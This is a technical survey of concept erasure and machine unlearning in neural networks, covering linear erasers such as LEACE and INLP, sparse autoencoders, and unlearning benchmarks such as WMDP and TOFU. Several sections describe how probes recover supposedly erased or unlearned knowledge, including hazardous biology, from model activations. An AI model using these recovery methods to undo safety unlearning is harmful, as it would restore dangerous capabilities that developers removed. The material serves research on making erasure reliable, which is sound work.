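# Concept erasure when related concepts are not neighbours in feature space: how completeness should be judged

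## How models represent concepts and what erasing one leaves

Concept erasure is the editing of a trained neural network so that it can no longer use a chosen concept and nobody can recover that concept from its internal workings. A concept here is anything someone wants a model to lose or keep, such as a topic, an object, a personal attribute or a body of facts. Unlearning is a related process that changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned some chosen material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, trace the demand for unlearning to privacy rules on deleting personal data, copyright disputes, and the wish to keep models from helping with dangerous tasks. Training a new model without the material would settle many of these requests, but for a large language model that costs far too much to repeat for every request.

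In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) formally define perfect erasure for a model M that assigns each input x a concept label M(x). After concept c is perfectly erased, the edited model gives a different label to every input that M labelled c and keeps M's label for every other input. This definition depends on clear boundaries between labels, which real knowledge lacks. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that is meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The scope of an erasure is the full set of concepts that someone wants it to remove, including those they never listed.

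### Concepts as directions

When a language model processes a text, each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation. A list of d numbers is also an arrow in a space of d dimensions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) starts with the classic example from some older language models, where the arrow from "queen" to "king" is roughly the arrow from "woman" to "man". One direction therefore stands for gender, and adding or subtracting it moves a word between female and male.

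The linear representation hypothesis extends this to concepts in general. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised a version in which an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly the corresponding property is present in the input. A direction that corresponds to an interpretable property is called a feature, and the space that contains these directions is called feature space. In this report, "near" and "far" always refer to distance in feature space.

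The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Whether a concept has a direction can also depend on how the researcher defines it. In a small model that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers trained to read a concept from activations) told black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers trained the probes to tell "my" stones from "your" stones, accuracy reached 99%. A probe may fail because the researcher trained it on the wrong concept, so a failed probe does not prove erasure.

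The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between them has a magnitude of about 0.016. A cosine near zero is therefore expected by chance and is not evidence that training specifically separated two concepts.

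High dimension also makes room for crowding. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, and Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks use this room to store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The price is interference, since one active feature makes every feature that overlaps with it look slightly active too. (Features that often occur together may even cluster, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, observe.)

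Superposition means that nobody can read off the features by looking at single neurons, because each neuron takes part in many of them. The most common tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, fᵢ is how active feature i is on this token, and most of the f's are zero. The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the activation when it is on. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text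 and pictures. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so the dictionary is incomplete, and a concept may well be represented in the part it misses.

### Where an edit acts

An engineer can intervene on the activations, on the weights, or on what the finished system lets through.

Activation edits happen while the model runs. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, give a common form, which amounts to replacing an activation h with h + (t − h·e)e, where e is a decoder direction of length 1. This sets the component of h along e to a chosen value t. A large t amplifies the feature, and t = 0 deletes the component. More elaborate schemes act only when they seem relevant. For example, Arguello, Pasquali and Kupssinskü (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, keep a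 small library of directions for the content to be forgotten, compare each query with it, and rotate the activations only on a match. Activation edits don't change the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit.

Weight edits change the model itself, usually by further training on a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples on which it should stay the same. The crudest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on the forget set. Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the activations instead of the answers. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes RMU as adjusting the weights so that activations on forget examples move toward a fixed random vector, while activations on retain examples still match those of the original model.

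Filters block unwanted questions or answers without changing the model. They can be good policy, but they leave the underlying knowledge intact. Yoon and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for something much stricter than most of these methods achieve. They require the edited model to be approximately indistinguishable from a reference model trained from scratch on D without F, where D is the training data and F is the forget set. This gives a definite standard only when someone can say exactly which training examples carried the unwanted material, and no such list exists for a request like "forget how to make weapons".

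Results on the forget and retain sets reveal little about the concepts in between. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) point out in *RippleBench* that evaluators usually draw the retain set from a generic exam of school and university subjects, so the two sets come from quite different material. A high score on general knowledge would therefore be little evidence that a model that has unlearned anthrax still understands flu or vaccines.

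### Three kinds of closeness

Asking what erasure does to "related" concepts requires a definition of "related", and the literature uses at least three measures that are easy to confuse.

Closeness in meaning is a property of the subject matter. Rinberg and colleagues list several ways to measure it, such as the path length between two concepts in a knowledge graph, the similarity of their descriptions, or how high one ranks in a search for the other. Their search over Wikipedia gives *Bacillus anthracis* as the third-closest article to the 2001 anthrax attacks, which seems right, but it also gives a music album as the closest article to Agent Orange. Their default measure is the cosine similarity between vectors that a separate text-embedding model computes from the articles. The term can mislead, because this similarity gives no information about where the model under test stores anything.

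Closeness in feature space is specific to one layer of one model and is usually measured by the cosine between two decoder directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the angle between two features is independent of how often they fire together. Two features can share a direction but never be active on the same input, or be perpendicular but rise and fall in perfect proportion. The second case matters for erasure because after one direction is deleted, a probe can still read the deleted concept perfectly from the other.

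The third measure compares training gradients. An example's gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change the model's error on that example. Moving the weights a small step η along the gradient g(x) of example x raises the error on x and changes the error on another example y by approximately η g(x)·g(y). The error on y therefore also rises if the two gradients point the same way, but hardly changes if they are perpendicular, even when the two examples are close in meaning.

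Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, found cases where similarity between gradients does not match similarity in meaning. A statement that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of some country and its negation have very similar gradients, so an edit that changes the answer to one also changes the answer to the other. The same fact in English and in Chinese gave gradients with a similarity near zero, and the edit did not carry over between languages. Yet many of the SAE features found by Templeton and colleagues respond to the same concept in several languages. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it looks as though two sentences can share a feature and still have unrelated gradients.

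*PrivUn* (2026), a study of unlearning private data, compares all three kinds of closeness in one experiment and finds that they differ in how well they predict unintended forgetting. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on emails from the Enron company, used gradient ascent to unlearn some of the personal details in them, and measured how far the model also forgot untargeted details. Gradient similarity to the targeted records predicted this forgetting well, with a correlation of 0.73. Activation similarity reached 0.36 at best. Position in the network of who wrote to whom, which stood in for human-readable relatedness, had a correlation of about −0.05. Email addresses are unusual because little meaning connects them, and the researchers contrast their result with work on general facts, where forgetting does seem to follow logical links.

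### What a projection leaves

The simplest erasure of all is to delete one direction from every activation, and here the effect on a related concept is a matter of school geometry. Let u be the direction to be erased and v the direction of a related concept, both of length 1, with cosine c = u·v. Deleting u turns v into

v′ = v − cu

and the squared length of what remains is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c². Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, start their analysis of shared features from the same formula. The numbers are less intuitive than the algebra:

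| Cosine with the erased direction | Angle | Squared length left | Length left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 51% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 73° | 91% | 95% |

When two concepts' directions have a cosine of 0.9, erasing one still leaves the other with 44% of its length. At a cosine of 0.3, it leaves about 95%. Both cosines are far above the 0.016 expected by chance in this space.

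Shortening a related concept's direction from v to v′ need not destroy information about the concept. Suppose the concept has strength s, so that its contribution to the activation changes from sv to sv′. A reader that still measures along v gets s(1 − c²), which is 0.19s when the cosine is 0.9. A reader that measures along v′ and divides by its squared length recovers s exactly, if there is no noise and the cosine is not 1 or −1. Shortening does make the signal more vulnerable to noise. If random noise is equally large in every direction, the signal-to-noise ratio falls in proportion to the remaining length, to 44% of its original value at a cosine of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. In a real model, interference from all the other features adds to that noise. A related concept with a clear signal will usually survive unless its direction is almost the same as the erased one.

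Samanta and colleagues show in toy networks that a feature's output can be weakened without becoming harder to read. They trained the networks to compress 16 features into four dimensions and reconstruct them, then divided the output for one feature, B, by 17. The probability that an input containing B scored higher than an input without it was 0.853 both before and after, because dividing every score by the same number does not change their ranking.

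The same experiment also shows that erasing one feature can damage another that was meant to be kept. The researchers had placed B and another feature, A, in exactly opposite directions, at a cosine c of −1. The formula depends on c², so opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones. Removing B's direction reduced the detection of B to chance, but it also more than doubled the error on A. When the overlap is less than total, a slanted projection can delete one direction and leave the other whole, but Samanta and colleagues prove that any such map must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − c²). This minimum is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and about 7 at 0.99, and noise along the stretched directions grows with it.

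This analysis covers one direction at one layer. A concept may occupy several directions, and an edit to the weights spreads according to gradients, which the formula leaves out. The arithmetic is still enough to show the problem. Suppose an engineer erases a concept, a probe for it drops to chance, and the model fails every question about it. If related concepts have almost the same direction as the target in feature space, these results apply to them too, but if their cosines with the target are 0.3 or less, the results are almost no evidence about them, and they are probably intact. The positions of related concepts have to be measured in each model.

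Researchers hold at least five views of what completeness means, and whether an intact neighbour counts as a failure depends on the view.

- Those who work on the geometry of representations call an erasure complete when no probe, or no probe of a stated kind, can read the concept from the model's activations.
- Most builders of benchmarks ask that the model fail a list of questions about the target and keep its scores on everything else.
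- Researchers who use SAEs want to find the features that carry the concept and switch them off.
- A more suspicious group, whose concern is knowledge that is hidden and not gone, requires that further training on other data should fail to bring the concept back.
- The most demanding view on scope is that an erasure must reach the related concepts as well, including those that nobody named in the forget set.

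## The view that no probe should be able to read the concept

A network computes everything after a given layer from that layer's activations. If those activations carry no information about a concept, no later layer can use the concept, whatever the prompt. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) builds on this argument, which is the best reason for judging an erasure by what a probe can read. But nobody can try every possible probe, so a claim of erasure is always relative to some class of probes. It applies to the model itself only if those probes are about as powerful as the rest of the network.

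Defining erasure relative to a class of probes also has advantages. A low benchmark score doesn't show who might still extract the concept or how. Linear guardedness, the condition that no linear probe predicts a concept better than a constant guess, specifies the attacker exactly. It doesn't require a list of test questions, and an engineer can sometimes prove that it holds.

### Removing one direction, then many

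The approach grew out of work on gender bias in word embeddings, older models that give every word a single fixed vector. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and deleted it from words that ought to be neutral. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that this had mostly hidden the bias. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) recounts that words with male associations still clustered together after the deletion, as did words with female associations. These associations remained along directions other than the he–she one.

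Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the hand-picked direction with directions learned in a loop, a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the concept, delete the direction it relies on from every vector, train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no such classifier beats guessing the most common class. They tried it on 7,500 male-associated, 7,500 female-associated and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Deleting ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for ten hand-picked ones (he–she, mother–father and so on). But the neighbourhoods largely survived, with the correlation between a profession's original gender bias and the bias of its 100 nearest neighbours falling only from 0.85 to 0.73.

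INLP also removes more dimensions than necessary. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove parts of speech from BERT, an early language model with 768-dimensional activations, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions and a classifier could still do better than chance. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well with a single projection, along the difference between the class averages, as INLP had with 35. Their projection also disturbed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

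R-LACE, a method from 2022, turns the loop into a game, which Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe as a minimax contest with a linear adversary. One player chooses a projection P that deletes a fixed number of dimensions, and the other chooses the linear probe w that best predicts the label Z from what remains:

max over P, min over w, of the average loss(w·Px, Z)

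On this view, erasure is complete when the best probe predicts the concept no better than a constant guess. R-LACE has to search for this point by gradient descent, and in Belrose and colleagues' comparison on BERT, it left probes performing slightly above chance.

### What linear guardedness requires

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs no search, because Belrose and colleagues found that linear guardedness is equivalent to the simpler condition that every class has the same average activation.

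A linear probe's average score on a class is just its score on the class's average activation. If the averages coincide, the probe gives every class the same score on average, and for any convex loss the variation around that average can only hurt, so a constant does at least as well. In the other direction, if the averages differ, a probe that leans slightly along the difference will beat the constant. For a label Z that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the cross-covariance with the activation X is

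a = Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages. Equal averages and zero cross-covariance are therefore the same thing.

Now apply a map r(x) = Px + b to every activation. The cross-covariance becomes Pa, so the map guards Z exactly when Pa = 0. Plenty of maps qualify, including the useless one that sends every activation to zero. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

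r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W rescales the space so that the variance is equal in every direction, Q projects onto the rescaled cross-covariance, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the covariance matrix Σ is invertible and the label has two values, this reduces to

r(x) = x − a · [aᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [aᵀΣ⁻¹a]

so LEACE subtracts a multiple of a single vector. In general this is a slanted projection. It deletes one dimension for a two-valued label and 17 for the 18 parts of speech that had cost INLP 360.

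### What erasing one label does to another

The same algebra settles what happens to a related concept. Let Z′ be a second label and a′ its cross-covariance with the activations. After LEACE has removed Z, what remains of a′ is

Pa′ = a′ − a · [aᵀΣ⁻¹a′] / [aᵀΣ⁻¹a]

This is zero only if a′ is a multiple of a. For two-valued labels, erasing Z therefore also guards Z′ only when the two differences between class averages lie along the same line. Otherwise, a linear probe can still predict Z′ better than a constant can. With more than two classes, a′ has to lie in the span of the vectors removed for Z.

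Two dimensions are enough to see how much better it does. Suppose the activations have variance 1 in every direction, and the class averages for Z differ only horizontally. LEACE then replaces every horizontal coordinate with its mean and leaves the vertical coordinate alone. Let Z′ have two equally common classes, each following a bell curve, with centres 0.8 on either side of the overall mean along a sloping line. Before the erasure the best linear probe for Z′ is right 91% of the time. Afterwards its accuracy depends on the slope:

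| Cosine between a and a′ | Best linear probe for Z′ after Z is erased |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 55% |
| 1 | 50% |

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, propose a score for this kind of interference. The score is the share of a probe's improvement over a constant guess for Z′ that disappears when LEACE removes Z. If the probe minimises squared error, the algebra above makes this share exactly c², where c is the cosine between a and a′ in coordinates where the variance is equal in every direction. This is also the share of one direction's squared length that is lost when the other is deleted. In other coordinates, the angle between the same two directions can be smaller or larger.

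Results with real labels are similar. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which reduced accuracy at predicting gender to chance. A new linear classifier trained on the edited representations still predicted the person's profession with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 79.3% before the edit, even though many professions in the dataset are heavily male or female.

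So guardedness applies to one label at a time. Erasing related concepts as well requires labelling each of them and adding its cross-covariance to the span, which removes up to one more dimension per two-valued label.

### Readable again within a group

Related concepts also tend to appear in the same texts, which causes problems even for the concept LEACE was meant to erase. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that even when gender is guarded across a whole set of biographies, a classifier could still tell male nurses from female nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) shows that this is unavoidable when two labels are associated.

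Let W be a second label that should stay readable, and split the data by it. The cross-covariance of the erased label Z then has two sources:

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(ν₁ − ν₀)

The vectors c₀ and c₁ are the cross-covariances with Z inside the groups W = 0 and W = 1, and q is the share of the data with W = 1. The shares of each group that have Z are ρ₀ and ρ₁, and the groups' average activations are ν₀ and ν₁. Linear guardedness sets the left side to zero. If the labels are associated (ρ₁ ≠ ρ₀) and W is still linearly readable (ν₁ ≠ ν₀), the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero, and Z must be linearly readable inside at least one group.

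Suppose an engineer guards "about anthrax" but keeps "about bacteria" readable. Every text about anthrax is about bacteria, so c₀ is zero and the trace can only be in c₁. Among texts about bacteria, a linear probe can still pick out the ones about anthrax better than a constant guess.

The last term also explains how erasure can damage a concept that was supposed to stay. When the two concepts often occur together, this term pulls the erased vector toward the one being kept, even if the model stores them in perpendicular directions.

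He and colleagues measured both effects on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. W was a collapsed lung and Z was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. After LEACE erased the tube from the outputs of an X-ray model, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771 when comparing patients with the same diagnosis, down from 0.870 before the erasure. A linear probe for collapsed lungs also fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

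Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes c₀ and c₁ and keeps the last term. The attacker did about as well as before (0.767), but the probe for collapsed lungs recovered to 0.865. However, anyone who can read the diagnosis can still guess whether a tube is present. Across 85 pairs of attributes in a large collection of face photographs, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the within-group leakage, depending on the image model. These experiments used no language models, though the equation holds for any activations.

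### Probes that are not linear

Most of that within-group leakage was nonlinear. On the X-rays, a linear attacker given the diagnosis scored only 0.606. Classes can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. If one forms a ring around the other, for example, distance from the centre separates them even though no straight line can. Ravfogel and colleagues found nonlinear leakage in their own word vectors. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A different kind of nonlinear classifier, which Gonen and Goldberg had used, scored no better than chance on the same vectors, so the failure of one nonlinear probe is weak evidence that another will fail.

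Even the linear guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested this for seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, in three language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted each eraser on 120 examples and tested a freshly trained probe on held-out ones. LEACE reduced the probe's accuracy from 89% to 66%, and INLP reduced it to 67% by removing 20 dimensions. Chance was 50%. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, an estimate of a is bound to be rough.

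Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without severely damaging the representation, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) offers one of at least two serious replies. Its method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that matches the classes' whole distributions, not only their averages, using a distance that is zero only when two distributions are identical. It works best after a first pass with LEACE. On word vectors, it reduced a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender from 100% to 51.8%. But erasing a nonlinearly stored concept with a linear projection may require discarding most of the space. On biographies, accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, where chance was 53.5%, but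 accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%, because the projection kept only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions. On tweets, a probe for the writer's dialect, used as a proxy for race, still reached 57.2% accuracy even though the projection kept only 15 dimensions.

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues replaced the projection with a trained encoder and decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a code, and the decoder must rebuild x from the code and the concept's true value. A penalty pushes the code toward statistical independence from the concept. Because the decoder is given the concept, it needs the code only for the remaining information about x. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is exactly independent of the concept, no probe of any kind can read the concept from the code, and no other code that is independent of the concept keeps more information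 about x.

The proof assumes that x is made from the concept and remaining content independent of it. Actual training only approaches this ideal, so the evidence for real models still comes from probes. On BERT representations of biographies, with probes predicting gender at about 56% accuracy, the method kept 74% accuracy on profession, compared with 61% for the best earlier method. On representations from a small Llama model, it kept 81% accuracy on profession, but probes could still predict gender at about 63%.

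A related concept belongs to the "remaining content", so under this theorem a perfect erasure preserves it completely if it is statistically independent of the target. Simai and colleagues simulated what happens without independence by making the target increasingly dependent on one of three hidden quantities. Recovery of the target stayed at chance throughout. The two unconnected quantities stayed almost perfectly recoverable, while the third gradually became less recoverable as the dependence grew. With an eraser this flexible, how much of a related concept is lost depends on how well it predicts the target, and no longer on the angle between their directions.

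### Hidden answers in unlearned language models

All these erasers edit representations directly. Most unlearning methods instead train a model to stop giving certain answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues asked what such training leaves in the activations.

Reisizadeh and colleagues begin by proving that training may remove information about an answer from a model's output while leaving all of it in the activation. A language model's last step turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token, and only the differences between scores affect the output. If moving along some direction v adds the same amount to every score, the output does not change, however much the position along v reveals about the answer. They let ε measure how far v is from this case, and show that the information about the answer that reaches the output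 through v is at most ε² times the variance of the answers' average positions along v. Their lower bound on the information in the activation doesn't contain ε. Training can therefore reduce the information that reaches the output to zero by changing only the last step.

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a new output layer on the activations of each layer of an unlearned model, using 80% of the forget set's questions and testing on the rest. This probe writes out an answer in words, which is harder than choosing among options. They tried it on invented biographies, news articles and a benchmark of hazardous biology, with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. In one case, a model unlearned with negative preference optimisation, a common method, answered 2004 when the correct year was 2005, while the probe at layer 28 produced 2005. On the news articles, models unlearned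 with each method they tested seemed to retain almost none of the text when asked to reproduce it, yet the probes recovered substantial passages from several layers. RMU had passed an earlier test with linear probes on the biology benchmark, but the new probes recovered considerable information after RMU unlearning.

Their remedy, PARS, trains the model against the best such probes at several layers at once. It beat the other methods on most measures, though some of the margins were small. The leakage score across 64 sampled replies to each question about the invented biographies was 84.3 for the original model, 75.9 for the best earlier method and 73.7 for PARS.

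It is hard to judge how much of the recovered material was left in the models after unlearning. The probes were trained on most of the forget set, and its questions overlap in subject, so a probe could have learned some of the answers from its own training. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original but report no test on a reference model that never saw the material. The experiment is good evidence that the output understates what the activations contain, but weaker evidence of the size of the difference.

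### Readable but unused

A critic could still object that a model need not use what a probe can read. Belrose and colleagues provide evidence for this in BERT. Linear probes read parts of speech best from the earlier layers, but erasing parts of speech from one layer at a time made little difference to the model's predictions until layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. Later layers might rebuild the information from nonlinear traces, so the early layers could matter more than these results suggest. Behaviour can also change without a change in what a probe can read. Razdan and Balamurugan compared two edits that differed only in whether they included a soft filter. Both edits are invertible, so a refitted linear probe can in principle recover the same information from either, yet 285 of 480 pairs of generated texts differed.

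Sometimes the model clearly uses what the probe reads. When Belrose and colleagues erased linearly readable part-of-speech information at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69.

How strong the objection is depends on who the attacker is. A hospital that shares representations of X-rays has to worry about anything the recipient can read from them, whether or not the original model used it. Anyone who releases a model's weights has the same concern, because someone who fine-tunes the model may be able to build on information it doesn't currently use.

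For knowledge held by a language model, though, the demand that no probe can read the concept can be too strict. A text about anthrax contains the word "anthrax", and a probe could probably recognise the topic from the activations of a model that had never learned any facts about the disease. To pass the test, an eraser would have to stop the model from representing the topic of its input, which goes well beyond removing what it knows about that topic. If a probe can read out a fact that the input does not contain, such as the year 2005 in the news example, that is much better evidence of retained knowledge, provided the same probe fails on a reference model.

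## The view that listed questions should fail and other abilities survive

A benchmark avoids the problem raised by the word "anthrax" because it tests whether a model can supply facts about the disease, not whether it recognises the topic. Evaluators usually prepare one list of questions that the model should fail after unlearning and another that it should answer as well as before. They call an erasure complete when the model's score on the first list has fallen to the level of guessing, or of a reference model, and its score on the second has barely changed.

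The best argument for this protocol is that it tests what users see. Someone who uses a model through a company's website sees its answers but never its activations, which is why *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scores answers. The test also takes less work than probing. Evaluators have to train a new probe for every layer of every model, but they can ask any model the same questions and compare the scores directly. The second list checks that the model keeps useful knowledge. As *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything has in a sense forgotten the target, but it is useless.

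### Questions about weapons

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous facts, because publishing the facts themselves would have defeated the purpose.

The benchmark is therefore valid only if related concepts are erased together. If a model stored dangerous facts apart from their harmless-looking neighbours, an engineer could erase the neighbours and leave the dangerous facts intact. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but the withheld questions came from the same experts and list of threats, so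 they are probably very similar to the public ones.

Guessing gives a score of 25%. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a high score doesn't prove danger, since building a weapon also takes the ability to combine many facts. But few unlearned models score exactly 25%. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of

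k + (1 − k)/4

so a score of 29.7%, which researchers usually describe as near chance, is what a model would get if it still knew about 6% of the answers. These could be scattered across the list, or they could cover one subject completely.

A model may also score at chance because it is broken and can no longer process the questions. Only the retain questions can rule this out.

### Invented authors

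WMDP has no reference model because its subject matter is scattered across the training data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by using invented knowledge. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, then trained models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. A second copy trained only on the remaining authors is a true reference model. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

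The forget score starts from a truth ratio for each question:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer)

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A model that knows the answer has a low R. Maini and colleagues compute R for every forget question in both the unlearned model and the reference model, then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the two sets of values. The test measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and turns it into a p-value, which serves as the score. A high p-value means that the test cannot tell the unlearned model from one that never met the authors. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses this measure.

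Failing to find a difference is weak evidence when there are few questions. With two forgotten authors there are 40 questions, and the gap has to exceed about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors there are 400 questions and a gap of 0.10 is enough, so the same imperfect unlearning could pass the test with two authors and fail it with 20.

Maini and colleagues calculate the retain score from three measures on each of three sets of questions, which cover the other invented authors, real authors, and general world facts. They combine the nine numbers with a harmonic mean, so one very low number greatly lowers the whole score. None of the four simple methods they tried did well. Even when the task was to forget two authors, no method's p-value reached 0.05, and on the larger tasks the models that forgot well became unusable.

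TOFU detects some spillover. When Maini and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter Llama model forget ten invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, those about real authors less so, and those about world facts hardly at all. But *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) notes that TOFU doesn't test the knowledge that is hardest to retain. The invented authors share a format more than a subject, and facts about one have almost no bearing on another, whereas real knowledge is rarely so separable.

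### Lowering the probability of an answer

Gradient ascent, the crudest training method, minimises

average over the forget set of log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Zhang and colleagues show why this goes wrong. In a simple classifier, the gradient stays about the same size even after the probability of the unwanted answer has fallen almost to zero, so the weights keep moving at a constant speed long after the model has forgotten. On TOFU, the model's general abilities soon collapsed and it produced gibberish.

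Gradient difference adds a second term, the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so that the model practises the retained answers while it loses the others. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also changes the forgetting term. Zhang and colleagues started from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and dropped the preferred ones. If r is the probability of the answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is

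(2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β)

The gradient of this loss is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The multiplier is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it is 0.18 when the answer has become a tenth as likely and 0.02 when it has become a hundredth as likely, so training slows as the model forgets. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Combined with a retain loss, NPO was the first method to get reasonable results when forgetting half of TOFU.

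The forgetting terms here do not include related concepts. If a related concept changes, it is because its gradient overlaps with those of the forget set, and the retain loss limits the change only to the extent that the retain set covers that concept.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, argue that low probability is the wrong target. They asked three models which book by an invented author shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model named the right book, a reference model made up a plausible title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". The original model assigned the lowest probability to the repeated word, so an objective that rewards unlikely text would score that reply above the reference model's answer. Lu and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict whose data a reply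 draws on, and reward replies that it does not trace to the forgotten authors.

### Scrambling activations and imitating a novice

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, write the loss of RMU, which works on activations, as

average over the forget set of ‖a(x) − cu‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖²

Here a(x) is the activation of the model being trained at one layer, a₀(x) is the original model's activation, u is a fixed random vector, and c and α are constants. Once the activation for a forget text is close to cu, later layers can extract little information about the text. Li and colleagues describe an earlier version, CUT, which replaced the random vector with the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice" and "You are an expert" prompts. On a 34-billion-parameter model, CUT reduced the WMDP biology score from 76.3% to 30.9% and the score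 on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, from 72.9% to 69.0%.

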